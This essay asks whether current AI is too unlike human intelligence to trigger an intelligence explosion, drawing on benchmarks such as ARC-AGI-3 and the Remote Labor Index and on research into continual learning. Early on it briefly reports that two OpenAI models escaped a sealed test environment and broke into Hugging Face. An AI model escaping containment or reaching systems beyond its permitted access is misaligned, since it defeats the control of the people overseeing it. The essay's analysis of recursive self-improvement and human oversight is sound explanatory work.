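# Is today's AI too unlike human intelligence to cause an intelligence explosion?

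## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of building better AI that years of progress happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly futurists and science-fiction writers. By 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were saying it had begun. Some critics replied that these executives misunderstood what AI is.

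In a podcast episode released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", using an older and looser word for much the same event as an intelligence explosion. ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that he and his colleagues used to discuss such a moment over lunch without taking it seriously. Days before the episode, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk also declared that the singularity had arrived, in reply to a post that mentioned the break-in.

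Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied on 31 July, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take the singularity to have two features: a machine improves itself over and over, and its intelligence exceeds ours. Today's AI, they argue, has neither. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, stay fixed after training. The model therefore learns nothing from what it does in use.
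2. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start, with data that people have curated and tens of thousands of specialist chips.
3. The systems have no body, no needs and no goals of their own.
4. Human intelligence is inseparable from having these things. There is therefore no single ladder that humans and machines both climb, and on which AI could pass us.
5. So nothing today answers to the description of a singularity, and the talk of machines surpassing us is confused.

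### How a current system is made and used

The first three premises concern engineering, so judging them takes some knowledge of how companies build these systems. A large language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with adjustable weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The program then compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts each weight slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. The resulting network can continue almost any document plausibly, and to do so it has had to learn a lot of grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning.

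A second stage, post-training, trains this predictor to complete tasks. Much of it is now reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check quickly, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. People don't have to write example solutions for this. The model attempts the same problem many times, the checker scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more probable. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific review of AI, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage.

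Then the company releases the model and the weights stop changing, so the same numbers process every user's request. Within one conversation, the model can use any text available to it, including a correction made a few minutes earlier, but it loses the correction when that text is gone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared using such a model to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". In his view, the model lacks continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience during use.

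An agent is a model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. On long jobs the record outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the agent also writes notes to files and reads them later. Any persistence an agent has comes from this surrounding software, which engineers call the scaffolding.

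### Which premises are facts, and which step is missing

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and it is correct for a released model of this kind. But although the weights stay fixed during use, the work a model does can still shape a later version. Riemer and Peter point out that the break-in at Hugging Face left the model responsible for it unchanged. That is because the break-in happened during a test. During reinforcement learning, similar attempts do change the weights, and the model learns from its own successes.

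The second premise is also a factual claim, and the two professors qualify it. They say models already generate training data, tune prompts, and write and run code that improves their scaffolding, though always inside a loop that people started. A week later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly reported that humans still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure, while parts of the loop are being put in place. Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that using today's tools to build better AI was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously, but was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The two camps agree on much of what happens inside the laboratories, and much of their disagreement is about how complete the loop must be to count as recursive self-improvement.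 Calling the loop "human-initiated" is also weak reassurance by itself, since the description would still be true if people only approved the budget and started the process.

Premise 3 combines a factual claim with a conceptual one. A language model plainly has no body or hunger, but whether an agent has goals depends on where one draws its boundary. Riemer and Peter draw it around the weights, which places the goal outside the agent, in text that the program supplies again at each cycle. If the boundary instead includes the whole running program, the agent contains a goal that guides it for hours, though a person assigned that goal. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the Hugging Face break-in were trying to finish a task that humans had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

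The fourth premise is about concepts. Riemer and Peter support it by observing that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, but this alone does not settle whether it makes sense to rank two such different sets of abilities.

If all four are true, they count against the claim that a singularity is happening now. Riemer and Peter set out to rebut that claim, and they write that AI cannot *yet* make itself smarter. To extend the argument to the future, a critic also needs the premise that an intelligence explosion requires human-like intelligence, meaning intelligence that learns, generalises and sets goals as people do. Riemer and Peter do not state this premise. Without it, AI could be unlike us and still set off runaway progress.

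Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, rejects a similar premise, that machines will never truly think because they lack consciousness or intentionality. She calls this a semantic distinction that disappears if we say "capability" instead of "intelligence", and cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that whether a computer can think is no more interesting a question than whether a submarine can swim. Her reply works against anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion requires a human-like mind by definition, but it is inadequate against critics who say that the research itself requires something people have and current systems lack, such as the ability to keep learning from a project for months. That objection is already about capability, and only evidence about what AI research requires can answer it.

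### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

One of the founding texts supports the critics' objection more than the others do, but none settles the matter in their favour. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

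Good defined his machine entirely by what it can do. He expected its builders to need a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It also doesn't need the machine to surpass people at everything, such as law or poetry, because the step that produces the explosion only requires it to surpass them at designing machines. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but each improvement might be harder to make than the last, and he gave no reason in this passage to think that the gains would outpace the difficulty.

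The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew on that passage when he popularised the other term. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" for the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and named its cause as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways in which that might come about:

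- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Riemer and Peter's paraphrase, in which *machine* intelligence overtakes ours and begins improving itself, covers only part of this list. In the last two cases, the superhuman entity is a person, or partly one, and no machine has to be like a human. But Vinge also wrote that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. So someone who thinks "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning can reasonably object to Vinge's account.

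Later definitions rely less on the comparison with people, though some still use it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give a more recent definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of such an event, summarises their definition as AI-driven progress speeding up so much that years of advances happen within months. The objection that today's AI is too unlike human intelligence has to succeed against this version, which specifies a rate of progress and leaves open what kind of mind, if any, produces it.

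### Soon, fast and sudden

People arguing about an intelligence explosion often confuse three properties. *Soon* refers to when it starts, *fast* to how quickly progress moves once it is under way, and *sudden* to whether it begins with a sharp break and little warning or after a build-up that people can watch. Vinge predicted all three. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, that it would probably go faster than any previous technical revolution, and that whatever set it off would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is not evidence about how fast an explosion would be.

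The mathematical meaning of "singularity" helps to distinguish the last two properties. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, in which the population N at time t is proportional to 1/(t\* − t). The formula has no finite value at the date t\*, which they put at 13 November 2026. On such a curve, if T years remain before t\*, the next doubling takes T/2 years. With sixteen years left it takes eight, then four, then two, then one, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because every doubling takes equally long. The hyperbola is smooth until t\*, so growth can become extremely fast without any jump. The fit also shows the risk of extrapolating, since the paper notes that the world's population was still finite a month before the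 predicted date.

Altman expects fast but gradual change, which he thinks has already begun. He wrote of doing perhaps a decade's research in a year, or even a month, but along "one smooth curve", with the singularity happening "bit by bit". Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, which involves an unmistakable break. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth triggered at a discrete point, and distinguishes it from AI gradually overtaking humans in one ability after another. She also reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that runaway self-improvement is possible, but that a slow ramp, with AI becoming steadily more useful for AI research, is more likely.

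An objection to one of these properties may not apply to the others. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related point about AI scepticism in general in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction.

### Narrow, unlike us, unable to improve itself

Critics also run together three claims: that AI is *narrow*, meaning competent at a single task or a small family of tasks; that it is *unlike human intelligence* in how it learns, generalises and comes by its goals; and that it *cannot improve itself*. In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque puts versions of the first and third in consecutive sentences, saying that machines have surpassed us only in some narrow domains and that human beings build, direct and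 gate the feedback loop that is beginning to form. Surpassing us only in narrow domains is different from being narrow, because a system can handle a very wide range of work and beat the best people at only a few parts of it. Riemer and Peter never call AI narrow. They credit it with outperforming nearly everyone at drafting contracts, writing code and explaining a diagnosis with empathy, a wider range of tasks than one would expect of a narrow system.

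Two familiar cases show that these claims are distinct. A program that learns Go by playing against itself is extremely narrow and learns nothing like a person, yet it improves until it plays better than any human, though within a procedure that people designed. A human scientist is general and human-like but cannot redesign her own brain. So evidence that AI is unlike us is not by itself evidence that it is narrow, and neither being unlike us nor being narrow shows that AI can't contribute to better AI.

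The word "itself" in the third claim is ambiguous. It may mean that a model alters its own weights while it runs, and Riemer and Peter rightly say that today's systems don't do this. It may mean that AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Axios defines full recursive self-improvement this way, and the industry had not achieved it when Axios wrote in August 2026. Or it may mean only that AI does some of the work that goes into its successor, which both sides accept. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, which a model could do without ever changing its own weights.

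## Are today's AI systems narrow?

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, could only play Go. It could not play chess or discuss the match it had just won. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes other narrow systems that are just as limited. A self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in clear view of its camera. Even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

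A language model is not narrow in this sense. A single trained network can translate a letter, find a bug in a program and plan a holiday. A critic can still argue that the model may cope with many tasks only because its training data covered them, and may fail at anything new. Testing that requires several kinds of measurement, each with its own weaknesses.

### Lambert's case for breadth

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that current AI is broad. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research speeds up a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert saw language models improving at many tasks at once. He saw no sign that they were progressing as AlphaGo did, when reinforcement learning in one domain made it play far better than any human.

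Lambert attributes this to the training environment. The rules of Go define every legal move and every game ends with a winner, so a program can play against itself millions of times and always learn which side did better. Software engineering and AI research have no such complete set of rules and no equally simple check. Lambert therefore expected models to become about 95% reliable at many things that worked 1–5% of the time when he wrote, but did not expect any system so intelligent that it would transform a whole field.

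He used this breadth as an argument against an intelligence explosion. Critics who call AI too narrow to cause one reach the same conclusion from the opposite premise. One reader, who thinks an explosion is likely, replied under the essay that breadth doesn't conflict with the forecast, which only requires AI that beats people at the overall task of AI research. The reply is right on this point, since a system can be both broad and very good at one thing.

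Mathematics has since become an example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the newer model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Both claims come from OpenAI itself. If they hold up, a general-purpose model has reached a peak that Lambert didn't foresee, though his explanation would lead one to look for a peak in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not.

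Lambert also gives a reason to distrust rising test scores. He says AI companies can't train on the test questions, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical. He thinks researchers seldom solve a domain without concentrating on it. So a model could improve on twenty tests because its makers worked on twenty separate problems.

### One score for many tests

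The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, into one number per model. This is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), of which Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. A simple average would not work, because different models have taken different tests, and 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one. The ECI instead uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is then

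score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a more capable model should score higher. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This method can compare two models that haven't taken the same test, as long as other models and tests connect them.

A single number that predicts most results is evidence against narrowness. Suppose Epoch applied the method to AlphaGo, a chess program and a translation program. Each would excel at one test and score nothing on the others, so no single number could predict the results. But a language model that beats another at coding will usually beat it at science questions too.

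But the method compares models with one another, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. If no model could remember anything from one day to the next, every model would fail a test of this ability, and the fit would assign the test a very high difficulty. The single number would still predict the results perfectly, so a good fit can't show that the models have the full range of human abilities.

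It also doesn't show that a single faculty produces all of a model's scores. Abilities may rise together because newer models have had more computing power, data and attention from engineers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found many abilities closely correlated with the computing power used in pre-training. An index also depends on which tests researchers have written, and many of those cover code and mathematics.

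Specialisation would show up in the results that the single number fails to predict. The leaderboards of Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, gave a rough picture of it in October 2026. Meta's Muse models held the top three places for both financial and legal reasoning, while Anthropic's held the top three for writing software tests. These are differences of emphasis between general systems, nothing like the gap between AlphaGo and a translation program.

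### An ability-by-ability profile

Finding weaknesses that all models share requires comparing them with people. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results.

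| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
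| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhyme, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal, comparing two items | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile is jagged, with high points that match or exceed human level and low points in things that people find easy. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The totals don't show that it also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, for visual reasoning and for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

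Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems have a narrower range of abilities than an educated person but far outperform that person at certain tasks. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, engineers give a model a huge amount of text at once so that it seems to remember a project. They think this makes models look more general than they are, and that it fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

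The total of 57 matters less than the row of zeros. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability equal weight, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a model with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so it shows where a model falls below that level but not how far it rises above it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are more than a year old.

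### ARC-AGI and the claim that AI cannot generalise

For years, people who thought AI could not generalise pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for instance by filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the solver needs no knowledge beyond basics such as objects, counting and simple geometry. People usually find the rule after two or three examples. Language models did badly for years despite training on far more text than any person reads, so the puzzles seemed to test a specifically human kind of abstraction.

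ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version but made the rules harder. High scores on these two versions are weaker evidence of generality than they look, because a narrow system can do well at the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, says that tiny specialised networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training had become competitive. The report also found that the reasoning of leading commercial models still depended on how well their knowledge covered the material. This led to new forms of contamination, where a model benefits from having been exposed to something close to the test. That was a fair point in the critics' favour at the beginning of 2026.

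ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contrasts this with the earlier versions, which measured "passive" reasoning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so solving a game by blind trial and error earns little.

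In the first ARC-AGI-3 results, reported in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of minimal set-up as the earlier models, and 99.9% with a different one.

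The human score of 100% means that people can solve every one of the games, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and Astra's scores come from a different set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish. Still, a score of 62.7% is probably not below human level.

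Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels in the more favourable set-up. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need to explore much more than a person. Astra kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. Learning the games this way is close to inferring unstated rules from feedback, an ability on which GPT-5 had scored zero a year earlier.

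### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software wrapped around a model during a test, like the scaffolding around an agent. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

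OpenAI had already argued for such features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn, without its earlier plans. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much output. On this reading, the lower score was the result of a harness that handicapped the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and a person who forgot their thoughts after each move would also play badly.

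TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system and not to the model alone. The strongest evidence for this is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions.

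Both readings are defensible. The lower score is a better guide to how well Astra manages its own memory, and the higher score is a better guide to how well it generalises. The added software provides general memory features that any developer can use, but no knowledge of the games, so the ability to work out unfamiliar rules must have come from the weights. The gap between the scores then looks like another symptom of the weakness in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, since the model can work out something new but needs outside help to retain it.

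Both scores contradict the claim that AI cannot generalise at all, but they are consistent with a more limited claim. ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Lambert's warning also applies here, since some of the games are public and a company could build thousands of similar ones for practice.

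### What happens with paid work

Freelance projects are much messier than puzzle games. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 of them, mostly from professionals on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

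At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, the best AI agent automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Some failures were subtle, but many were absurd. Agents delivered corrupted or empty files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that the agents often could not check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at it or operating it.

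The scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and by October 2026 Scale Labs listed 21.25% for Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project. The budgets and software changed too. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives an original budget of $30 per project. For the later tests, the evaluators allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. Those are sensible ways to find out what a model can do, but they mean that the rise from 2.5% to 21.25% reflects better software and more money as well as better models.

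Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The rate of about one in five is therefore not an estimate of how many jobs AI could take over. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, where AI might do worse, and back-end programming, which the evaluation platform can't display easily and where AI would probably do better.

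The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate did not fall on jobs that take people longer, so it does not use the index to calculate a time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. Models could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. If AI were a weaker version of a human freelancer, one would expect it to manage short jobs and fail at long ones.

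The weak spots are mostly in seeing, hearing and using software that requires looking at the screen. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety had the same weakness. It rated GPT-5.5's work acceptable almost three times as often as people did, partly because catching a fake like this requires opening the 3D file and looking at it.

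The gap remains in newer models. On the Scale Labs leaderboards, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 99.22% on a demanding set of software engineering tasks but 55.4% on a test of intuitive visual reasoning, the top score on that test. The visual test has no human score, so it can't prove that people would do better. Together with the failed floor plans and renders, though, the result suggests that the unevenness in GPT-5's profile has lasted into the current generation.

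Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They argue that neither an obvious blunder nor excellent results on one kind of test are enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. People on both sides often cite this kind of evidence, whether a screenshot of a chatbot's silly mistake or a headline about a perfect score. A broad sample of work, such as the freelance projects, is better evidence.

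### What "narrow" can still mean

Current language models are not literally narrow. Hoque's claim that machines surpass us only in narrow domains is easier to defend, although those domains now include much of mathematics and programming. It is also fair to say that AI has a narrower set of basic abilities than an educated adult, as long as one specifies which abilities are missing. The best-documented gaps are in long-term memory and in visual and auditory work.

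Another version of this view is that AI is strong mainly where a program can verify the result. This fits much of the evidence. Reinforcement learning needs a way to check results, and mathematics, code with tests and games with a definite goal all provide one. A program can't quickly check whether a client would be happy with a ring design.

Two findings don't fit so well. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the models' few successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects, where quality is a matter of taste. The models probably benefited from the enormous number of such examples in their training data. Models also fail many tasks whose results can be checked. The best model passed only 45.9% of the 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which have verifiable outcomes. A likely explanation is that companies can't yet generate such tasks in bulk for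 training, as they can with coding exercises.

So it would be more accurate to say that AI is strong where its makers have either plentiful examples or easy, automatic checks, and much less dependable elsewhere. If critics mean this by "narrow", they have a point, and it bears directly on an intelligence explosion because AI research includes both kinds of work. AI is well suited to writing and testing code. Lambert would say it is less suited to much of the rest, which depends on exploring messy data and on hunches about which expensive experiment to run.

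## How does AI's learning differ from a human's?

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories because its weights stay fixed in use, whereas a person keeps learning while working. Critics who call AI too unlike us to improve itself often start from this difference. Many add that models need far more data than people, have no body and take their goals from someone else. Since 2025, researchers have narrowed some of these gaps but have hardly narrowed others.

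### Why the weights stay fixed

A company could keep adjusting a model's weights while customers use it, but one reason not to is that new training damages old knowledge. Each fact depends on a huge number of weights, and each weight helps to store many facts. Training that changes those weights to add something new does nothing to preserve what else they store. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this effect to 1989 and defines catastrophic forgetting as a substantial loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning. The original training run avoids most of the harm by mixing all subjects together, so that the model is repeatedly trained on each of them. A model that learned on the job would not have this repetition, so a month of work on tax returns might make it worse at chemistry.

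People forget too, but gradually. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes this to two parts of the brain that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that barely overlap, so a new memory doesn't overwrite the others. The neocortex changes slowly, much as an artificial network does in training. Language models have only a counterpart to the slow part. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

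The other reason is trust. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of numbers. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing this certification, not the computing time. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, made a similar point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He said a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which raises problems of security and consistency.

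Riemer and Peter's first premise, that a released model learns nothing from what it does, is therefore true partly because of a commercial decision. A lab that used a model only for its own research would have fewer approvals to lose, but it would still have to deal with forgetting.

### Learning from the prompt

In a remark quoted by The Week, Nick Bostrom describes a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. That recruit resembles a model that starts with an empty prompt, but an agent often starts with a record of earlier jobs. Researchers call learning from such a record, without changing the model's weights, in-context learning. It is like giving the recruit a file about all the previous days every morning, and how much that helps depends on how well the recruit uses the file.

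*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six domains, from software engineering to poker. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it needs fewer, so working out the conventions early helps it on later questions. Halfway through, the table names and the format of some columns change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

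A strong model could do well at this without learning anything. To allow for that, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every question, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, using the simplest method, which was to keep the whole history in the prompt. When the same model wrote notes for itself instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the whole history in the prompt and 8.6% with a dedicated memory system called ACE, which cost more than three times as much. Agents also tended to stick to early wrong conclusions after feedback contradicted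 them. On a set of epidemiological studies, the best system learned almost nothing.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, which are assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 running in its Claude Code software, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These results are weaker evidence about learning than they seem, because an agent may fail a level either because it did not retain an earlier lesson or because the assignment was too hard for it anyway. The completion rate does not distinguish between these causes, but Asawa and colleagues' test does, through its comparison with a fresh start.

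In-context learning can still help a great deal. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each task before it could learn anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without memory and 49.4% of the time with records of its earlier attempts in the prompt. Also changing its weights through reinforcement learning raised this only to 51.6%.

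*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, sets out the argument that weights never need to change after release if prompts become long enough. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If six months of experience fit in the prompt, the model could look back at it. Six months is about a thousand working hours, or 20 million tokens at normal reading speed, while a million-token prompt holds about fifty hours. Engineers could plausibly close that gap. A harder problem is that models don't use what is already in the prompt very well, as the database test shows, and a longer history contains more stale information that can mislead them.

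### Models that change their own weights

Other researchers are trying to store what a model learns in its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that works a little like a student revising for an exam. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A program trains the model on these notes, then tests it on the passage without showing it the text. The model learns to write better notes by training on the ones that led to good answers.

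Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself barely helped (33.5%). Training on its own notes raised the score to 39.7%, and after two rounds of practice at writing notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly better than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. SEAL also raised the success rate on ARC puzzles from 20% to 72.5%, but there were only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked them because the model could solve them under ideal settings. When the model was trained on one passage after another, its score on the earlier ones gradually declined.

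Google's attempt changes the architecture. Behrouz and colleagues point out that the parts of a standard language model work at only two speeds. The attention mechanism, which relates each word to the text before it, responds to every new word, while the layers that hold most of the model's long-term knowledge never change after training. Google's experimental model, Hope, has layers that update at several speeds in between. Fast layers pick up new information and soon lose it, while slower ones keep it longer and can partly restore what the fast ones have lost. According to IBM's account, Hope beat a standard model on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. Goodhart thinks the results suggest that updating layers at several speeds reduces forgetting, but don't resolve the problem.

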